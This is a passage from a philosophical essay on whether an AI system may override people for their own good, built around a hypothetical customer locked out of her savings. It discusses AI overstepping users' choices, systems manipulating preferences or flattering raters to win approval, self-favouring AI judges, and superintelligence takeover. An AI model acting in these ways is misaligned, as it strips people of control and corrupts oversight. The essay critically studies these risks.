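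The company's only reason for locking Mara out is that she would have a better retirement. On Parry's view, she has withdrawn that reason, so the company must find another or leave her alone. It could still freeze the account to stop her laundering money, because that reason doesn't depend on what is good for her.

LSE's summary of the 2026 paper describes the wrong as benefiting people "without adequately consulting our will". This would cover customers who never objected because nobody asked them, as well as those who refused.

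Van Oosterum finds the analogy with property mysterious. He grants that some reasons are *about* Mara, but finds it unclear how they could belong to her, or how she could switch them off. Part of this worry seems answerable, because people often change each other's reasons by deciding to, as when they make a promise or consent to surgery. But this shows only that powers of this kind exist, and van Oosterum is right that Parry still has to show that we have the power to switch off reasons that are about us.

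### Can the debunker attack these accounts?

The accounts disagree about what the wrong is, but each makes only modest assumptions about the person it protects.

| Account | What would wrong Mara | What it assumes about her |
|---|---|---|
| Feinberg | Entering her domain | She is competent, and the decision is hers |
| Shiffrin and Quong | Replacing her judgement because of a low opinion of it | She is able to run her own life |
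| Enoch and Groll | Acting for her good despite her will | She has made up her mind |
| Darwall | Ignoring her authority to object | She can make claims and answer those of others |
| Parry | Justifying the lockout by a benefit she refused | She has refused competently |

The last column includes no claim that Mara desires control, let alone that she desires it for its own sake. Her desire probably explains why she refused, but it isn't what gives her refusal authority. Similarly, an election official has to count a vote even if the voter supports a party only because her parents did.

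The debunker could answer that Mara's refusal is incompetent because it comes from an evolved desire. But evolution has shaped the desires behind nearly every choice people make, so by the same reasoning their consent would be incompetent too, including the consent of customers who gladly hand over their accounts.

A better strategy is to attack the intuition that overriding people wrongs them. It is easy to imagine how we came to have it. People who resented being pushed around, and showed it, would often have kept more of their food. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm has argued that hunter-gatherers band together against anyone who tries to dominate the group. Pressures like these might have given us strong feelings about sovereignty and respect whether or not anyone has rights.

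As with pleasure and health, the story could also undermine the debunker's own side. The conviction that we ought to help people, which the company needs, presumably comes partly from the care our ancestors gave their children. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer think one moral principle, that everyone's good counts equally, escapes this problem. A debunker could keep this principle, discard rights as a relic, and decide by weighing benefits. This argument is stronger than the one about the desire for control because it would supply the permission that step 4 needs.

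The principle still needs an account of what is good for people, which the debunker can't easily supply. Debunking also only undermines our reasons for a belief, so even if our belief in rights has an unreliable origin, that wouldn't show that Mara has no right to refuse. The company would then be unsure whether the lockout wrongs her, and going ahead would be reckless with only a few points to gain and gentler options available.

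### When the benefit is large enough

Conly rejects the charge of disrespect altogether, because she thinks it isn't insulting to treat people as fallible when they are. Respecting the man with the antifreeze doesn't require letting him drink it.

She is right that respect can't require us to pretend that people reason better than they do. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks it is wrong just to have a low opinion of someone's reasoning, but Enoch had already given up that view. Mara is only asking the company to accept her answer, which it can do without overrating her.

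Birks's *How wrong is Paternalism?* (2018) notes that nearly everyone would stop a drunk man from driving, although this interferes with his autonomy as much as many paternalistic acts do. People who think that interfering with autonomy makes paternalism wrong overall must therefore explain why autonomy protects choices that affect only oneself so much more strongly than choices that affect others. The paper argues that neither well-being nor autonomy explains this adequately. Feinberg could reply that the road lies outside the driver's domain. That seems correct, though a sceptic may feel it only redescribes the difference.

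Van Oosterum's main test is a case he adapts from Richard Arneson. Tom is a competent adult who wants to end his life because of a disappointment, such as losing a job he had hoped for. He knows he will probably change his mind, but he has refused his friends' appeals. Van Oosterum thinks it is permissible for his friends to stop him, and most readers will agree.

This is hard to reconcile with Parry's account. His defenders might reply, following David Owens, that we can wrong someone without acting wrongly. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you are helping a stranger hit by a car, you wrong your friend but do the right thing. Perhaps Tom's friends also wrong him permissibly. But something has to justify the wrong, and here it could only be Tom's own good, which he has ruled out as a justification.

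Enoch and Groll face a related choice about how strongly autonomy excludes a person's good. If the exclusion is complete, nobody may save Tom. If a large enough benefit can overcome it, autonomy is simply one weighty consideration among others. Van Oosterum considers a threshold, with autonomy excluding small benefits but not the prevention of death. He objects that any particular threshold looks arbitrary (why death and not excruciating pain?) and that someone other than the person concerned would set it. He concludes that we should just weigh autonomy against well-being.

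Tom's case may be less awkward than this suggests, since he expects to disagree with his present self. But philosophers commonly take the moderate position that paternalism always wrongs people to some degree, though a large enough benefit can justify it.

This position still gives a clear answer about Mara. Suppose the company may override her only if the gain to her exceeds a threshold set by how serious a wrong it is to override her. On the invented numbers used earlier, overriding her ordinary refusal gains 1 point over leaving her alone when the system errs 10% of the time, and 6 points when it never errs. Stopping her payment to the fraudster gains 56. Any threshold from 6 to just under 56 therefore forbids the company from overriding her refusal, even with a perfect system, but allows it to block the payment if nothing milder would work.

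The moderate position is less reassuring about a future with better AI. If overriding someone's refusal of treatment would give her twenty more healthy years, the gain might exceed any threshold a moderate would accept. Hospitals don't currently reason this way, because competent patients' right to refuse treatment sets the threshold either very high or too high for any benefit to meet. Anyone who wants to preserve that right however good AI becomes will have to defend something closer to Feinberg's absolute view and explain how to handle Tom's case.

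### A kind master is still a master

While all these accounts object to acts, the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) objects to a kind of power, even if nobody uses it. According to Philip Pettit, its leading modern defender, one person dominates another to the extent that they can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the people affected have no effective way to control or contest it. A slave whose master is too kind ever to give an order is still unfree, because he can do as he chooses only while his master stays kind.

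Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many researchers have since worked on making such a system friendly. Sparrow argues that friendliness would not solve the basic problem, because we would still be like pets, even if the AI treated us kindly.

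Sparrow considers a system that asks people what they want and then carries it out, like a civil service. He replies that citizens are free under a government only if they can check it when it fails to persuade them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Most writers on superintelligence expect it to be able to defeat any such attempt. A guarantee that the system will never want to harm us wouldn't help, because it would still have the power to do so. It would have to be unable to act against our interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build it that way. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous if its idea of our interests turned out to differ from ours.

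People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks we would fail it, and would spend our time trying to please the machine as dogs try to please us. He concludes that we have strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

This argument doesn't depend on a desire for control either, since a contented pet is no freer than a resentful one. Unlike the others, it also applies to Mara before the company overrides her. If the company could take her account whenever it liked, and no court or regulator would make it give the account back, it would dominate her even if it only ever sent her polite advice. It would dominate her much less if she could appeal to an independent body or move her savings to a rival.

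The best reply is Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), which replaces the AI with God. A perfectly good God would have more power than any machine, and human beings couldn't overthrow him. If Sparrow's reasoning works, we should want God not to exist. Luck considers the features that might distinguish the two cases. God would be benevolent and might consult us, but the same could be true of a friendly AI. We don't usually think God is less of an agent because he couldn't form an evil desire, so perhaps a machine with similar limits could be an agent too. And nobody could face God as an equal. So anyone who would welcome God's existence has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

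The premise most open to doubt is that if we should want to be free, we should want nothing to dominate us. Freedom could be a great good, and it could still be worth giving up some of it for a greater good. In that case, Luck has shown that domination might be acceptable on balance, but not that people under a friendly superintelligence would be free.

Sparrow could answer in two ways. He could accept the conclusion about God, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel did when he wrote that he didn't want there to be a God. He could also point out that God is perfectly good by definition, whereas people would have to test whether an AI system is good, and would discover any mistake only after they had lost the power to correct it. The second answer is stronger because it doesn't require sceptics and believers to agree about God.

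### Handing over a society

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether humanity as a whole should let AI decide. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November), Mills (2026) reported that some employees at Anthropic have come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. The reasoning she describes is that refusing AI control becomes irrational or even unethical once it can demonstrably cure diseases, prevent disasters and keep people from harming themselves better than any person can. This is the move from step 3 to step 4 applied to humanity as a whole, without debunking the desire for control.

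Mills linked the view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told an interviewer in February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". She also reported his remark that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide less well. Executives at rival companies had been arguing for human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

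Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. In his statement, which NDTV Profit printed in full, he said defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but said that even if it were true, no society should give up its legitimacy or self-determination to become more efficient or secure. He thought the same argument applied word for word to government by AI.

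This reply has the same form as Feinberg's. Amodei didn't say that people enjoy voting or vote wisely, so debunking the desire for control would not weaken his argument.

He also accused the article of confusing AI governing the world with AI doing a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought automating tasks could save many lives, but he saw a case for limits where it threatens jobs or where AI builds its own successors without meaningful human supervision. He added that people will often prefer to do things themselves even if AI does them better, and that no single decision-maker should settle all these questions.

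The distinction is a good one, but the size of the task is a poor guide to where the line falls. Managing a pension is a task. If Mara asks the system to do it, the system works for her. If it locks her out and makes exactly the same trades, it governs her, at least in this part of her life. Supporters of handing over control like to cite self-driving cars, which divide in the same way. Someone who buys one has delegated the driving, while a ban on human drivers would override people. (Such a ban would mostly protect other road users, so it needn't be paternalistic. Much of what falls under "safety-critical" is like this.)

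The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that Amodei's answer didn't address his earlier remarks. It compared his caution about AI building AI with Anthropic's stock-market filing, where the company said that each new Claude model directly speeds up the development of the next. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thought Mills's framing uncharitable and confirmed that the statement matched what Amodei had said publicly before. But he objected that no AI company has a workable plan for superintelligence that doesn't end with AI in charge. The only alternative he knew of that wasn't at least as bad was not to build it.

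Amodei replied to his rivals that they sell much the same products and differ mainly in their slogans. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, also found that the two sides differed less in practice than it sounded, since Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" in terms close to Amodei's own. Axios stood by its report.

The harder problem for everyone in this dispute is the combined effect of delegating many tasks to AI. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, describes a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than people can. Human managers only slow the firm down, so its owners have a strong incentive to hand over control. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, people lose their leading role in it without ever voting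 to give it up. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball saying that people in the industry expect this because it seems inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. No one in this scenario overrides anyone, so the accounts of paternalism barely apply to it. The republican account is more relevant, because people could end up depending on systems that they can no longer contest.

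A deliberate handover would raise the question of consent. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks what part the agreement of most of humanity would play. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, if we had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. It matters who "we" are, because Mara can hand over an account that is hers, but a society has no single will. Even a fair vote to hand over its future would override everyone who voted against, and people not yet born would have no vote.

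Democracies override minorities every day. Pettit argues that this can be compatible with freedom because the losers can keep contesting a decision and may get it reversed. A law that put every pension under an AI system might satisfy him if voters could repeal it, though Feinberg would still object that it invaded Mara's domain. Both would object to a permanent handover, however large the majority that supported it.

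### Can an AI disrespect anyone?

The insult Quong describes requires a judgement about the other person. *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* likewise treats distrust of someone's agency as part of paternalism. But the system that locks Mara out may only have compared two forecasts, without distrusting her in any sense that matters.

But the company can't remove the insult by automating the decision. Someone there decided that a better forecast was enough reason to override a customer, and gave the system the means to do it. That person judged how much customers' refusals matter without ever having heard of Mara.

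Tailoring the system to individuals may even make things worse. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that paternalism by the state has an advantage over paternalism between individuals. A general law makes few distinctions between people, so it carries less risk of stigma and avoids an unhealthy relationship with the person it restricts. A seatbelt law, for example, applies to all drivers and doesn't imply that any particular one is careless. An AI with detailed records could interfere only with people who were making mistakes, which seemed to be an advantage over Conly's laws. On this argument it is also a drawback, because every customer the system locked out would know that she had been singled out for making a mistake.

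For Feinberg and Parry, the wrongdoer doesn't need to have any attitude, because someone can trespass without meaning disrespect. But only an agent can violate a right. A tree that falls on Mara's fence damages it without violating her rights, though the neighbour who let the tree rot may be to blame. If an AI system is like the tree, the people who built and deployed it are entirely responsible for the wrong. They are responsible even if none of them chose the lockout and the system learned in training to protect account balances that way, because they gave it the power to act on what it had learned.

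A system is less like a tree if it understands a refusal, can explain why it ought to respect that refusal, and could act on that explanation. Current systems can do much of this, but whether it makes them responsible for anything is an open question. Darwall's account sets a demanding standard because it ties wronging people to being answerable to them. The system may be able to offer Mara a fluent apology, but it has no money to compensate her, and she can't take it to court. Even if it could share the blame, the company would still be responsible for its own part, as an employer is when an employee follows a bad policy. Mara needs a person at the company who has the authority to give her account back and must answer to her if they don't.

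## Can a system be trusted to judge which desires are debunked?

Suppose the objections so far fail for some people. If a customer wants control only to get a good pension, and won't believe that the system would get her a better one, perhaps the company may override her. The company would still have to tell her apart from customers like Mara, who may want control for its own sake. With half a million accounts, it would probably leave that judgment to the AI system, which has everyone's records and takes over an account whenever it judges that the customer's desire doesn't count.

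### How many people would it misjudge?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 customers want to keep control of their savings, 200 purely as a means and 800 at least partly for its own sake. If the system classifies 90% of each group correctly, it flags 180 of the 200 for override, but also 80 of the 800. So 80 of its 260 overrides, or 31%, are mistakes.

The system makes so many mistakes because it should leave most of the people it examines alone. If 700 of the 1,000 people wanted control purely as a means, the same system would flag 630 people correctly and 30 wrongly, so just under 5% of its overrides would be mistakes.

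| Customers in 1,000 who want control purely as a means | Mistaken overrides at 90% accuracy | Mistaken overrides at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68% | 16% |
| 200 | 31% | 4% |
| 500 | 10% | 1% |
| 700 | 5% | Under 1% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In the online experiment by Freundt and colleagues, about a fifth of participants would pay nothing either way, as we would expect of people who want control only as a means. But they were only choosing between two gambles, and they might care a great deal about managing their own pension or choosing their own doctor.

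The system's accuracy is just as uncertain. An email provider can test a spam filter by asking people which messages were spam. To test its classifier, Mara's company would need customers whose motives it already knew, and the obvious way to learn a customer's motive is to ask her. If the company trusts her answer, it hardly needs the classifier, and if it doesn't, it has little to check the classifier against. It could measure each customer's control premium instead, but an hour of games for small sums is a weak basis for taking over someone's savings.

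Many people may not fit either label. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research suggesting that preferences come in layers, from passing wants and practical goals to a sense of identity and lasting values. Mara may want control for reasons in all four layers. She enjoys moving money around on a Sunday evening, she thinks it keeps the fees down, she sees herself as someone who pays her own way, and she values independence. A system that found only the practical goal in her records would misclassify her even if that finding was correct.

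The company would also be judging only people who refuse its offer, since it has no reason to override anyone who accepts. Suppose three-quarters of the 200 accept after seeing the system's returns, as do a quarter of the 800. That leaves 50 people who want control purely as a means and 600 who don't. At 90% accuracy, the system would flag 45 people correctly and 60 wrongly, so 57% of its overrides would be mistakes. Even if purely instrumental desires are common in general, they could be rare among people who have seen the evidence and still refused.

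### A judge with a stake in the verdict

The system's mistakes may lean in one direction, because the desire it is judging keeps the company out of the account. The discussion so far has assumed that the mistakes are random.

In a 2021 study, the economists Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels examined what people do when they can restrict a stranger's options. People with this power, called choice architects, tended to push the stranger towards what they themselves would have picked, while leaving the stranger some room to choose. For example, an architect might remove the options that most favoured immediate money from a choice between money now and more money later. The researchers called this projective paternalism.

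In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) tested whether architects are less likely to intervene when people understand their options. A Chooser faced a choice between €15 for certain and a lottery worth €16 on average, and an architect could let him choose or impose one of the two. The architect always knew the lottery's odds, while some Choosers knew them fully and others knew little or nothing. Architects intervened over 60% less often when the Chooser had full information. This suggests that they would be less likely to intervene with Mara, who knows the odds. The result also fits an American study by Björn Bartling and others, in which few architects restricted people's choices but many gave them information.

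The architects who did intervene usually imposed the option they preferred themselves. In one version, Grossmann told them what a Chooser would have wanted with full information, so they could simply have carried out his informed wish. They did move towards it, but their own preference mattered to a similar extent. Grossmann describes their behaviour with a formula in which φ is the weight an architect gives to her own preference:

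value of an option = φ × (1 if she prefers it, otherwise 0) + (1 − φ) × (1 if the Chooser prefers it, otherwise 0)

He estimates φ at about one-third. Suppose an architect prefers the €15 and thinks there is a chance p that the Chooser would want the lottery. To her, the lottery is worth ⅔p and the €15 is worth ⅓ + ⅔(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.75, so if she intervenes at all, she should impose the lottery only when she is more than 75% sure that the Chooser wants it.

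Architects also favoured the safe option more than people's preferences warranted. When both people preferred the €15, architects who imposed an option chose it 79.6% of the time, but when both preferred the lottery, they chose the lottery only 52.2% of the time. Grossmann suggests that they were drawn to the option nobody could regret. A company might likewise put a risk-taker's savings into a low-risk pension to avoid being sued.

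The experiment also showed how an architect can make a Chooser look as though he needs help by withholding information. About 80% of architects gave the Chooser information when they could, but those who intervened were 29.7 percentage points less likely to provide it. Grossmann found that only about 3.3% seemed to withhold information strategically. But these architects were choosing for a stranger whose winnings made no difference to them, whereas Mara's company earns fees on every account it takes over.

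AI systems may have a bias of their own. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models tended to score their own summaries above others that human judges thought equally good. A model's work may also be worse than a person's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been giving models some of its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holding them to the standards it expects of people. None of the six models that Hong discusses in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) met those standards.

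These findings concern summaries and office work rather than desires. But to decide that Mara's control is worth nothing, the system has to compare a retirement it planned with one she planned. Returns can be checked against the market, but there is no similar check if the system overrates its own plan for how she should live.

### Approval that the system creates

Customers' later approval may not show that the company judged their desires correctly, because living under the system may have changed what they want. If the company locks out 1,000 people and 900 of them are glad five years later, it could cite their approval as evidence that it was right, even if the system had produced that approval.

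*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. In the standard model of an AI system that learns from rewards, the system's actions change the world, and one fixed reward function scores each step. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the actions can also change the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so one version of a person may approve of an action that another version hates. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every version the person could become.

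In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. It turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, then showing him conspiracy theories for n steps scores:

−100 + 100(n − 1)

Bob's reactions total 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that adds them up as they occur and plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him. Similarly, a system might lock Mara out because she would hate it for a month and then stop minding.

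The obvious remedy is to count a different version of the person. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this and find a weakness in each:

| Whose view counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Their final view | Ignores what they wanted earlier, so any influence that wins them over is acceptable |
| Their initial view | Can lock them into old wishes, or pursue goals they have abandoned |
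| The views they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on those views, and can still lead to harmful influence |
| Their view at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave the system unable to do much |
| Their view of the next step only | Some harmful influence works immediately, as clickbait does |
| One view chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
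| Every view they could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The seventh row includes Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more. The last row has the strictest test, which allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as inaction. A lockout fails this test because the present Mara prefers to be left alone, even though the later Mara might be pleased with it. Carroll and colleagues admit that the test is often too cautious, since it would also stop a therapist from helping a man who currently wants to stay as he is. That caution seems about right for a policy that takes away someone's control of her savings.

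They also point out that the equations don't distinguish good influence from bad. If we replace the conspiracy theories with a change for the better, the same numbers describe a system that helps Bob. Similarly, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgements shift between sessions, a system has to determine why. It should follow the change if they were learning what they thought, but perhaps not if they had stopped paying attention. Kanwal and Tran want designers to measure and limit influence over people's preferences, and to aim for changes that people endorse on reflection. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population whose members also influence one another.

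Current training methods already have some of this weakness. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which Carroll and colleagues compare to counting only the person's final view. A chatbot can then earn high ratings by flattering the raters or hiding its mistakes. Preference models score answers during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer more likely to disempower the user.

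Long before AI, people defended their power over others by pointing to how content those others seemed. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, recalls that slaveholders in the American South called their slaves happy, and that Northerners often remarked on how happy the slaves looked as they worked and sang. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom can't be truly happy. That claim is hard to prove and stronger than we need here. We need only the claim that someone who profits from another person's dependence is an unreliable source on how that person feels about it.

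### When nobody is left to notice a mistake

If the system misjudges Mara but she keeps her account, she can go on complaining, compare her results with the system's and eventually prove it wrong. All of this is harder once it has locked her out, and even harder if it has locked out everyone else too.

Suppose 1,000 customers manage their own savings, and each has a 10% chance of making the same serious mistake. If their choices are independent, about 100 will make it, and the rest will do noticeably better. Now suppose one system manages all the accounts and has a 10% chance of making that mistake on every account at once. The expected number of victims is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. If it is 1,000, no customer will have done better by choosing differently, so the mistake will be much easier to miss.

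The philosopher Philipp Koralus develops this concern in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025). He argues that markets and science work well because many people try things, see what happens and adjust, without central direction. He thinks their ability to adapt matters more in the long run than whatever they have achieved so far.

One of his examples is retirement saving. For much of the twentieth century, many employees in Europe and the United States could expect a pension based on their salary, and could sensibly take what their employer gave them without much thought. Then the rules changed, and the same habit became costly. Employers responded by enrolling people automatically, usually in index funds, which buy shares across a whole market. Koralus suggests that this default could also go wrong. Markets might become less stable if too much money flowed into index funds, or privately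 owned AI companies might come to dominate the economy while the funds held only publicly traded ones. He doesn't predict either outcome, but he worries that people who have never had to think about their pensions will be slow to notice such a change.

Koralus also thinks people partly discover what they value by making decisions. If an AI system narrows the decisions they face, it may shape the standards by which they later judge whether to keep using it. Tailoring the system to each person, which Sunstein recommends for his Choice Engines, could make this worse. People can discuss and object to a warning label that everyone sees, but they may never realise they have a common complaint if each of them gets a different push.

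Koralus may be too confident in people who decide for themselves. Independent savers can copy one another into a bubble, and a central system could experiment by managing some accounts differently from others. But the company running it would control what it tested and which results it published. Customers who manage their own money can learn things the company might choose not to test or publish.

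Krook imagines the same problem for a whole society. He compares a benevolent superhuman AI to a conservator, someone a court appoints to run the affairs of a person who can't. People could insist on deciding for themselves and do worse, or submit to the system. If they submitted, they would gradually lose the skill to decide, much as McCord fears, and institutions would come to resist human decisions as slow and unreliable. An ordinary conservator answers to an independent court, but in Krook's future the people who might have staffed that court also depend on the system.

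A right of appeal would help if it let people challenge the goal the system pursues. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that most research on appealing against automated decisions assumes the goal is already fixed. For example, someone who is refused a loan learns what would have got it approved. Such an appeal might let Mara show that the system had underestimated her returns, but it wouldn't let her argue that her account was never only about returns.

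### Judging desires before AI

Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about whether outsiders may dismiss what people say they want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He called such preferences adaptive, because people unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can get. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied a similar idea to poverty and oppression. A woman who has never been allowed to study or earn money may say she doesn't want to, and a government that only satisfied her preferences would leave her without an education or income.

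This is the strongest precedent for the debunker, because it shows that a desire's history can be a good reason not to take it at face value. Most of us wouldn't accept a lifelong prisoner's lack of interest in travel as a reason to keep them in prison.

But critics have shown how easily outsiders misjudge other people's preferences. Uma Narayan discussed women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who lived in seclusion and veiled themselves. They could describe what they lost and gained by seclusion, and were bargaining within narrow limits, though a visitor might take them for dupes. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are perfectly reasonable, and that the person's endorsement distinguishes them from the fox's scorn for the grapes he can't reach. For example, a runner who takes up swimming after a knee injury and comes to love it isn't deceiving herself.

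Elster also proposed a test: if someone wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, necessity can't have shaped the desire. Mara could hand over her account tomorrow, so her desire to keep control of it passes. A customer who has been locked out for ten years and says she never much liked managing money anyway would fail. Her contentment is sour grapes, and the company would cite it in its defence.

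People who worry about adaptive preferences usually recommend giving the woman a school place and an income, then seeing what she wants. If she still prefers to stay at home, she can. Misjudging her wastes a school place, which is less serious than taking away Mara's account. So even where the precedent supports suspicion of someone's desires, it supports giving them more options, whereas a lockout takes options away.

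### Could an audit make the system trustworthy?

A defender of the system can fairly reply that people misjudge desires too. Doctors, relatives and judges already decide whether someone's refusal reflects what they really want, and they may be tired, prejudiced or hoping to inherit. Grossmann's architects had nothing to gain and still imposed their own tastes. An AI system is easier to check in one respect, because an auditor can give it the same case a thousand times and change a single detail, which nobody can do with Mara's brother-in-law.

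An auditor would first need to know how often the system is wrong about people who have refused its offer, since its accuracy among all customers could be misleading. The auditor could give a random sample of the people it flagged full control of their accounts for a year, then let them choose whether to keep that control. If most kept it after seeing their results, that would be strong evidence against the company's classifier. The test must not rely on complaints, because people may not recognise that they have been harmed. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgements, but they warn that they could detect one only if the user recognised the harm within the same conversation.

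To test for partiality, the auditor could prepare pairs of customer files that are identical except that an override would raise the company's fees in one and lower them in the other. An impartial system would give both customers the same verdict. The auditor could also hide which of two retirement plans came from the system and see whether it still favored its own.

Influence is harder to measure, because the auditor needs to know how people's desires would have changed without the system. The company could leave a random group of customers alone and compare them with the rest over several years. This would be a practical version of the comparison with inaction that Carroll and colleagues use to define influence. Kanwal and Tran point out that even asking people what they want can affect their answers, so both groups should get the same questions, preferably from someone other than the company.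 An audit should also record how many people asked for their accounts back, how many got them, how long it took, and whether they could still manage them.

Some existing audits show how a system's judgments can go wrong. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models follow the rules that their own developers publish, using each developer's model to judge its own answers. By this measure, Anthropic's models followed the rules about 82% of the time, OpenAI's about 76% and Google's 64%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the problem with the judges is still relevant. OpenAI's rules called for generic advice and a disclaimer in emergencies, and the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could have saved a life.

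Ahmed and colleagues at least had written rules to test against. An audit of Mara's system could establish that it applies the company's definition of a debunked desire consistently and without favouring the company, but not that the definition is right. If the company defined a debunked desire as one that lowers a customer's returns, the system could pass every test and still override every customer who cares about anything besides returns.

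### What developers ask of their models

The leading developers don't ask their models to make this judgement. In the constitution it published in January 2026, for example, Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid encouraging reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection, which makes the user's considered view the standard, wherever the desire came from.

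OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. The version that Ahmed and colleagues tested requires a model to try to prevent imminent harm, but even then the model "must avoid overstepping or being judgemental about the situation or prescriptive about the solution". A model that followed this rule would warn Mara about the fraudster posing as her bank, but it wouldn't take over her savings.

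Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 differs in emphasis, ranking human control above a model's capability, autonomy and success at a task, according to the education technology magazine THE Journal. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication.

"Human control" here could mean control by whoever runs the system, in Mara's case the company. A model could follow every instruction from the company's staff, shut down on request, and lock her out because they told it to. Anthropic addresses this conflict more directly by letting businesses that build on Claude restrict what it does for their customers, but not use it against those customers' basic interests. The company would reply that a bigger pension is in Mara's interests, and Claude would then have to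 decide whether her refusal is decisive.

*Positive Alignment* distinguishes "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them live up to their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. By this standard the lockout is an imposition even if the company has guessed Mara's goals correctly, because she never authorised it. The paper is a research proposal whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't bind any of the three companies.

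Rules for models also leave a practical gap. Mara's company could ask a model only to estimate, from her records, how likely it is that she wants control purely as a means. Ordinary software could then freeze every account with a score above 80%. The model's estimate might be quite accurate, but nothing given to the model would show that the software used it to lock her out.
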